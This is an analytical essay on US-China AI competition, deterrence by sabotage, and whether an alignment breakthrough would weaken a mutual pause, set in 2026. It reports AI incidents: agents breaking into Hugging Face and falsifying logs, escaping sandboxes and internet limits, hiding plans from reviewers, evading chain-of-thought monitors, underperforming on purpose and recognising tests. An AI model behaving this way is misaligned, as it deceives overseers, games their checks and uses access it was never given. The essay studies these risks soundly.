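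Alternatively, developers could bind the system to terms that both governments accept. Delaney suggests that the United States could write two rules into its models' specifications, the documents that define how they should behave. The models would have to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and they would have to block any attempt to create an AI without this safeguard, because a government could otherwise train an unrestricted replacement.

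A system that kept these rules would threaten China much less than an obedient one, though it could still help the US put heavy economic pressure on China. But Delaney doubts that the US would restrict itself so tightly. China would also need a way to check that the system had these rules and would keep them, since developers can easily retrain many current models to drop their restrictions.

Domestic rules for AI are unlikely to reassure a foreign government. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI systems to take reasonable care not to harm the public, to avoid lying and to be loyal to whomever they serve. These duties suit a commercial assistant, but a superintelligence loyal to the White House would do little to reassure Beijing. Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligence should put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal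 orders. But their concern is domestic coups, and a system could respect the American constitution and still help an elected president coerce China. Only terms that Chinese negotiators had helped write would address China's fear of coercion.

Alignment progress could ease a rival's fear of domination, because a government cannot credibly promise how its system will behave if it does not know how to set the system's goals. But the same breakthrough could let the government build either an obedient weapon or a system that keeps a treaty, and the rival's response would depend on which it expected.

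### Thresholds for sabotage

If the owner chose obedience, the rival would have to fall back on deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that threats of sabotage could deter as nuclear weapons do. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps each too small to justify a response.

Hendrycks and colleagues would set the threshold for a response at an intelligence recursion. MIRI's essay *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's view, not the institute's, objects that this is the last possible moment to respond. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can grow smoothly until people do almost none of it. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows even less.

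Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. No rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. Governments can also explain their limits through continuing talks, and an early, limited response can show a rival that it has gone too far. This is a fair answer if there is time for both. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, but Forethought fears it could take days or weeks if Plan A collapsed, which would leave no time for talks or limited responses.

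An alignment breakthrough would add a dispute about why the line exists. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie threats to recursion partly because recursion is such a risky way to develop AI, and they hope the threats would push states towards safer methods. An owner that knew how to keep a recursion under control would argue that the reason for the line had gone. Its rival would still want the line to preserve the balance of power, but the owner might never have agreed to a line for that purpose.

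### Visibility and escalation

Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is possible now, because security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced state can obtain their information. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), however, argues that outsiders find it extremely hard to monitor or respond to advanced AI development, because companies do it inside commercial clouds.

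Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control agreements work best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman apply this theory to superintelligence and find arms control promising, because a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary AI work. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, however, Vaynman and Volpe themselves place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are often identical. Both conclusions may be right, since Vaynman and Volpe are discussing AI in general. But a superintelligence project that grew slowly out of commercial work would be hard to tell apart from that work.

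Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a state needs a convincing threat to gain access for inspections, but cannot convincingly threaten to punish activity it cannot see without that access. It could make a threat unrelated to AI instead, but that would be blackmail, which most governments would resist.

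Even well-aimed sabotage may only delay a project. In the MIRI essay's war games, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other, and both keep building, but more slowly. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state that halts its programme under threat of sabotage loses about as much as one that continues and is attacked, so it has little reason to halt.

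Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its defiance would reveal its intentions. But this is a weaker claim than the original one, that a state would refrain from bidding for dominance because it expected others to stop it.

Sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of sabotaging an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. That is a reasonable reply to somebody who wants to race, but it does not answer Mazarr, who would have both governments promise not to attack each other's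 projects. Nor does it answer Frelinger and Mueller, who want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want both countries to leave their data centres exposed.

Delaney thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it about 60 per cent likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage and, if that happened, about 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. They are one researcher's judgements, and the last two are not really independent, because China is less likely to act if it expects America to fight back. If a breakthrough made America more defiant and cut the chance of it backing down to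 40 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 17 per cent.

### Could a rival detect or deter an alignment result?

The MIRI essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that the other side can monitor whether the red line has been crossed. A ban on discovering alignment methods would clearly fail this condition, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not a method that might fit on a few pages.

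Such a ban would also be perverse, because if somebody is going to build superintelligence, everyone is safer when the builder knows how to control it. A government that damaged its rival's alignment research might face the same project a year later with worse safeguards. Tampering with an aligned system could be just as unwise if it damaged the system's alignment but left its capabilities intact.

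The rival would therefore have to tolerate the discovery and try to deter the owner from using it. This may be possible. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres, so a government with a secret alignment method would still have to break the pause where others could watch, though it would need less time to finish. An owner that trusted its method would also press on when its systems began to behave strangely, whereas a state without one might slow down or stop. The rival would have to respond earlier than before, but would not know this if the owner had kept the discovery secret.

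One remedy, which the MIRI essay recommends, is to limit the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power before anyone has a system capable of replacing AI researchers. A limit on computing power does not depend on who knows how to align AI, so a secret breakthrough would not make the limit harder to monitor. But it would delay many of AI's benefits, and whoever held a breakthrough would lose the most from the delay.

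Weak security would make a hidden discovery easier to find. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might advise AI companies against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see their work. But a rival that could see the alignment method could copy it. The owner would then lose its advantage, and in the earlier model both governments would have a reason to race.

All of this depends on superintelligence continuing to need big data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that. A rival might then miss both the discovery and the project that followed it, and threats of sabotage could not deter either.

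### Would the advantage be decisive?

Much of this fear would be misplaced if a rival could not dominate a nuclear-armed state even with superintelligence. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that this depends on whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence. If it does, one state could coerce and dominate all the others.

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues' volume, James Fearon thinks it unlikely that even enormous economic growth from AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. His best example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion, and America's vastly greater wealth and firepower have not persuaded it to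 give them up. Fearon also doubts that AI could reliably find nuclear submarines.

According to Fearon, nuclear weapons turned conflict between great powers from a contest of strength, which the stronger side usually wins, into an auction. Each side bids by accepting some risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. A Chinese government fighting for its survival would probably accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

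To change this, superintelligence would have to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once or provide a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts it could do either. Such an attack would involve thousands of untested steps, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could also disconnect its command systems from computer networks or hide its weapons more carefully. New weapons would give a rival time to notice and adapt, because even a brilliant design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

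The weakness of this case is that it concerns technology nobody has seen. Fearon accepts that AI able to control the minds of generals or political leaders would defeat his argument, though he thinks we might by then have at least five problems worse than nuclear war. He also accepts that AI could help a state seize territory of less than vital importance, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He thinks even a small improvement in first-strike capability could be dangerous, because the other side would try to restore its deterrent, and the resulting arms race could be dangerous even if that side succeeded.

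Delaney agrees that disabling a nuclear arsenal would be very hard, and that an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly achieve its aims in a conflict but might still suffer heavy losses, from an overwhelming one, which alone would make those losses negligible. A state whose advantage was decisive but not overwhelming might prefer to leave its rival alone and enjoy its own rapid growth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that even the first state to develop AGI is less likely to gain a decisive advantage than many people think.

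Governments may act on their fears anyway. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would lead a state to attack a rival to stop it from developing AGI. According to Import AI, a newsletter, much depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Delaney's 70 per cent is likewise an estimate of what China will expect, not of what would happen. An alignment breakthrough could add to the instability, because headlines about a safe route to superintelligence might convince sceptical officials that it was coming soon.

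### How long would a lead last?

Wildeford and Delaney described China as only about six months behind the United States in AI, based on evidence from 2022 to 2025. ChinaTalk more recently put the gap at six to seven months. Both figures are analysts' estimates, and the comparison is hard to make because the two countries' models have different strengths.

If progress continues at its present speed, a six-month lead looks too small for domination, but recursive self-improvement could turn it into a much larger gap in capability. Suppose the United States starts a process of self-improvement that makes progress ten times faster, and China reaches the same starting point six months later. By then the United States would be ahead by five years of progress at today's pace, and the gap would stay at five years if China then progressed just as fast. If progress were a hundred times faster, the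 gap would be 50 years.

Theft could close the gap. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model today, and Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. But a stolen model needs chips to run on. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States starts with ten times as much computing power as China, so it could run about ten times as many copies of the same system. Delaney thinks this advantage might be enough to keep China behind. A leader could also use its own systems to improve its security, which might leave China with only an old copy.

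Slow progress would help the state that is behind. Katzke and Futerman expect the benefits of gradual AI development to spread across borders, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did, so a state could stay competitive without being first. The United States would pull away only if recursive self-improvement was fast, US security held, and computing power mattered enough for the larger US stock of chips to outweigh whatever China could copy.

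Even a lead of several decades would not be permanent unless the United States could stop China from catching up. It would have to keep interfering with China's data centres and chip factories for as long as China kept rebuilding them. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, China could resist each attempt by raising the risk of nuclear war. An American president might then have to accept that risk repeatedly to preserve a lead that had already made the country rich and secure.

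## Whether fear of losing control restrains Washington and Beijing

The argument that an alignment breakthrough would weaken a pause starts from the premise that each government holds back partly because it fears losing control of superintelligence. A sceptic can answer that neither government is holding back. If so, a breakthrough would remove no restraint, and the two countries would keep racing much as before.

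The sceptic can accept that officials know about the danger. According to an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, both governments understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first, so each comes to accept the risk as a normal part of competing. The essay calls this situation the "suicide region".

The essay goes too far in claiming that it is rational to ignore the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that fears disaster enough is better off pausing, even while its rival races. But the essay could still be right about how the two governments behave, and much of what their officials said in 2026 supports that view.

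### American officials on the race

In mid-September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes similar remarks from Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Cruz conceded that AI might be dangerous, but treated the danger as a reason for the US to build it first.

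Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, reasons in much the same way. On 20 November he said that the lead held by American laboratories was the country's "shield" against foreign AI and that there was "no turning back", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). On this view, the more dangerous AI becomes, the more a lead is worth. Bad news about AI's dangers would then make Washington hurry rather than hold back, as the premise requires. But Bessent was talking about foreign hackers who use AI. A lead over China offers no protection against a system that escapes from an American laboratory, and may make an escape more likely if the laboratory cut corners to get ahead.

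American policy has followed the same line. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore drafting new limits on China's computing power while it prepared for talks with China on AI safety. A government can sensibly do both, but so far only the effort to limit computing power has produced a binding rule.

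### Whether China is racing

Beijing has also rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees the idea as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". In September Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, but he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Because Amodei's proposal would have kept China behind, this answer is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a halt that bound both countries equally. Neither government seems to have publicly proposed such a halt.

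It is also unclear whether China is trying to build superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, traces how American companies and officials spread the story of a race with China. The story took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American technology would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors used the same threat to argue for a bigger military AI budget. Some officials in the Biden administration later came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance, and the United States restricted chip exports to slow China down. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page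 newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".

The article suggests that the story may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. Its account of the story's history is good evidence of who promoted it and what they stood to gain, but weaker evidence about China, because a company can profit from a true claim.

The direct evidence on China is mixed. CNAS thinks AGI is not the guiding goal there that it is in Silicon Valley. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Yet Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A company that automates its own research could get close to superintelligence without aiming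 for it. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

If Beijing is not aiming for superintelligence, a Chinese alignment breakthrough would probably change little. An American one might lead China to start trying to build superintelligence, because Beijing would learn that its rival had a safe way to do so.

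### Signs of fear in Beijing

Xi has spoken about the danger more plainly than Trump has. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said that countries must work together to keep it under human control. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. These measures would manage AI as it develops, without requiring anyone to stop developing it.

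It is also hard to tell whether Chinese leaders use "human control" to mean ordinary regulation or the power to stop a superintelligence. When Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference, he asked how people would get along with machines that had begun to think. *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily on closing the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't, quotes the speech. It mentions the risk of AI running out of control in passing, then turns to training courses, mobile networks and data. Premier Li Qiang called in November for people to remain in control of intelligent machines, and in the same speech he opposed a "digital iron curtain", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026).

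The clearest statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory. In jacquesthibs's summary, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is very close to the fear that the premise requires. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article does not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a change in policy.

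### What the two governments have agreed

The joint steps began in May. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The September summit in Washington ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it did produce an understanding on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical apart from the name they use for the technology. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

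In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in September Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Another report on the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), points out that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

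The channel is meant to keep accidents from being mistaken for attacks. If an AI agent from an American laboratory accidentally shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Beijing might take it for an attack unless Washington warned it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how bad an incident must be before one government tells the other. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a working channel would mainly help crisis stability, since two governments can warn each other promptly about accidents and still build as fast as they can.

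After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump seemed to go further. He told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails". In the Chinese record of the meeting, Xi makes one remark about AI, after others on drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud. He says that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI is always under human control (reproduced in Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026).

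Trump's other remarks that week suggest that the guardrails would restrict little. On the day of the meeting he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI, though he also said "we have to be careful". According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he repeated at the press conference on guardrails that whoever wins the AI race wins. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

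The understanding on military decisions is the only guardrail that either side has described in any detail. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent as saying that it would not affect the competition between the two countries. Xi and President Biden made a similar agreement in 2024, that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

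The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but neither seems to have announced a result by early December. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was then only days away. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States sought "strategic stability" with China and also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported. (Xi uses the phrase too. Both men appear to mean a steady relationship in general, and neither was talking about limits on new weapons.)

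### The bad news of July 2026

If fear of losing control restrains a government, bad news about alignment should make it hold back more, just as a breakthrough should make it hold back less. The news got worse in 2026, which makes it possible to test this. What the two governments did in response is better evidence than what they said, because either can easily express concern without acting on it.

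Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *Incident Technical Report* (2026). VOA reported that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and other laboratories reported similar incidents.

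The companies did hold back. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month an agent in another training run got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused again, this time saying it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026). By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. Anthropic's delay to pretraining, described earlier, followed on 30 November.

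People in the industry also spoke up. An Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction made headlines in September. Alexandr Wang, who had paid for the advertisement about winning the "AI War" and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on superintelligence on 22 November. VOA reported that he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than people.

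OpenAI's second pause is a small example of the restraint that the premise describes. OpenAI stopped when it trusted its safeguards less and promised to resume when it had better ones, so an advance in safety would end the pause. But fear of losing control was probably not its only motive, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers also has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers. The events of July also can't explain every pause, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

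Neither government did anything comparable. In Washington, some Democrats in Congress asked Johnson to delay a recess to pass AI safeguards, and he replied with his warning about losing the race. Their colleague Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and does not limit what the companies build (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In Beijing, Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control, but no limit on Chinese development appears to have followed. Chinese officials could also regard the July intrusion as an American company's failure.

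Neither the agreement to hold the dialogue nor Xi's remarks in June and July can have been a reaction to what OpenAI's agents did, although the dialogue and the incident channel both took shape after July. Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May. Xi warned about loss of control in June, and his July remarks appear to be the ones in Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), published on 17 July, three days before OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion.

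The July intrusion may well have influenced the design of the incident channel, which the two governments agreed to in September. Triolo thinks an alert would probably be triggered by an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, which is almost exactly what happened in July. The sentences announcing the channel do not mention the intrusion. If it did influence the design, it led the two governments to prepare for accidents but did not change their pace of development.

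### Does racing prove a lack of fear?

The July test is evidence against the premise, but weaker evidence than a sceptic might hope, because the intrusion was not a full loss of control and an official could reasonably treat it as a cybersecurity problem.

In the earlier model's example of two equal states with a *C* of 5, each does better to race if the other does, even when the risk of losing control is 15 per cent. If the speed advantage stays the same, neither should stop alone unless the risk rises above about 22.5 per cent. One contained break-in might not raise anybody's estimate by that much. If pausing left a government with no chance of winning, it should never stop alone in this model, because its rival's system would expose it to the same danger anyway.

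A government may be very frightened of losing control and still race because it expects the other to race. Such fear restrains neither side today, but it could support a pause if each came to believe that the other would stop. An alignment breakthrough would then do harm even before any pause was in place, because it would reduce this fear and make a pause harder to agree on.

However, a government that feared losing control and kept building only because it distrusted its rival would have good reason to propose a mutual halt, or at least to ask how the two sides could verify one. Neither Washington nor Beijing has done so in public. Both have asked for talks on testing and accidents, which a government would want if it intended to keep building but preferred to avoid trouble. Private proposals are possible, but nothing either government did in 2026 suggests them.

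### How much weight the premise can bear

Fear of losing control currently does little to restrain Washington, where fear of falling behind clearly outweighs it. The president and the official in charge of the talks both treat staying ahead as the first requirement of safety, and the November chip rule put that view into practice. But American policy on AI depends heavily on a few people, and Trump moved from "sick conspiracy" to "joint guardrails" in about two months. A worse incident or a different president could change that policy again.

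The case that fear of losing control restrains leaders is a little stronger for Beijing, because Xi himhas named the danger and the Party's leading journal has described it in detail. But Beijing objects to slowing down on the grounds that it would be left permanently behind. It opposed the November chip rule, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, and it is trying to build its own supply of chips. Fear of falling behind probably outweighs fear of losing control in Beijing too, but this judgement is less certain than the one about Washington, because outsiders know much less about how Chinese leaders weigh the two.

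Evidence from 2026 can also mislead, because the premise concerns governments that have already agreed to a pause. Leaders who had signed such an agreement would have to think about the risks quite differently from the leaders described here. If a frightening accident had persuaded them to sign, fear of losing control would be restraining them, and a breakthrough in alignment could remove that restraint. But they might also have signed because they feared mass unemployment or sabotage, or because the pause was part of a larger bargain over trade and Taiwan. The events of July influenced companies much more than they influenced either government, which suggests that the two states would agree to a pause only if they had some of these other motives. A breakthrough in alignment would leave most of those motives in place.

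## Whether a rival would believe an alignment breakthrough

When fear of losing control holds a government back, an alignment breakthrough can weaken that restraint only if someone believes it works. Nobody can test a method on a superintelligence before one exists, so belief would have to rest on tests of weaker systems, theory, and the reputation of whoever made the claim.

### Three audiences

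The developer of a new method would know the most about it, because its staff would have the model, the training records and the results of tests that went badly. They would also have spent years on the method and might make a lot of money from it. Officials in the developer's government would depend largely on what the company told them. The rival state would have published papers, public statements and whatever its spies could find.

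Anthropic's reports on its own incidents in 2026 show how each successive audience has less evidence to go on. Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, got into outside computer systems four times during cybersecurity tests. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic found that a configuration error had left it online. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress this error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, then later retreated from that claim. If the critic is right, even the developer changed its interpretation of its own evidence.

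In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some less serious cases, several of them on US government websites. The company briefed the White House, but it left the organisations' names and some details out of the public version to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason to omit them, but an official in Beijing has no way to check that it is the real one.

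### Real or false, believed or disbelieved

The earlier worked example of two equal states gives a rough idea of the stakes. In it, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control. A real breakthrough cuts the owner's risk to 3 per cent without slowing the owner down, while a false one leaves it at 15 per cent. The table gives the chance that somebody loses control if the owner's government believes in the method and leaves the pause, and the rival sees this and responds as the model predicts.

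| | Rival believes the breakthrough | Rival disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Breakthrough is real** | 2.5% (owner races, rival stays paused) | 9% (both race) |
| **Breakthrough is false** | 12% (owner races, rival stays paused) | 15% (both race) |

If the breakthrough is real and the rival believes it, the pause ends with little danger of an accident, but the rival has to fear domination.

If the breakthrough is real but the rival doesn't believe in it, the rival expects the owner to lose control and races with its own unsafe methods. The rival then accounts for 7.5 of the 9 percentage points of risk, so the owner has a selfish reason to convince it that the method works.

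If both sides believe a false breakthrough, its owner abandons the pause and faces the danger that the pause was meant to prevent. In the model, the owner expects a payoff of 0.67 from racing but gets 0.08, compared with 0.50 if it had kept the pause. The rival has no reason to warn it. If the owner had published the method, the rival might adopt it and race too, and both governments would then be running a 15 per cent risk while believing it to be 3 per cent.

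If China recognised that a US alignment breakthrough was false, it could try to warn the United States. The warning would be hard to believe, because China would want the United States to doubt its method whether or not the method worked. If the warning fails, both countries race, and the risk is as high as if nobody had discovered anything.

Neither government needs to be close to certain before it acts. With these figures, the owner does better to leave the pause once it is about 71 per cent sure that the method works. If the owner races, the rival does better to stay paused only if it is at least 55 per cent sure that the method works. Both would therefore race if the owner were 75 per cent sure and the rival 50 per cent sure, and two honest experts could easily differ by that much. Other figures would change both thresholds, but an owner that races when it is 75 per cent sure always accepts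 a one-in-four chance that the method does not work.

### What present evidence can establish

The results laboratories published in 2026 are more modest than any of this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. It covered ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small, freely available model. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agent tried again.

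The best methods reduced all ten failures, both on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

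In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This result is more relevant because anyone who tried to align a superintelligence would also be training something more capable than themselves. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on a common capability index.

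The agents could improve only what the tests measured, and there are no tests for failures that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks. Some failures may also appear only during work that lasts for days. Testing for these would slow each experiment, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. In eight cases they tried to hide a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of this affected the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of known faults, but much weaker evidence about a system clever enough to hide its faults.

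Developers' own tests also show improvement. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

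Anthropic's models were behaving better in tests, but its overall rating of the danger got worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report released with the model in July, says the company had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Fable 5, "very low". By 1 September the rating had risen to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The incidents had made Anthropic less sure of what its tests were missing. The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 later that month, and again for Mythos 5.2.

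OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a similarly mixed account of GPT-6 Astra. It describes Astra as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol did and includes less that would incriminate it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as calling the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

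OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed Astra to hide, and it found no sign of reasoning in a secret code. Even so, a suspicious reader could think that Astra drew fewer flags either because it behaved better or because it revealed less in its reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried most that other companies might copy Astra's design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

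### Models that recognise a test

The most serious doubt about all such tests is that the model may know it is taking one. Asking the model is not enough, because models do not always put such awareness into words, as Anthropic reported of Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic can partly check for it by examining a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does not say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

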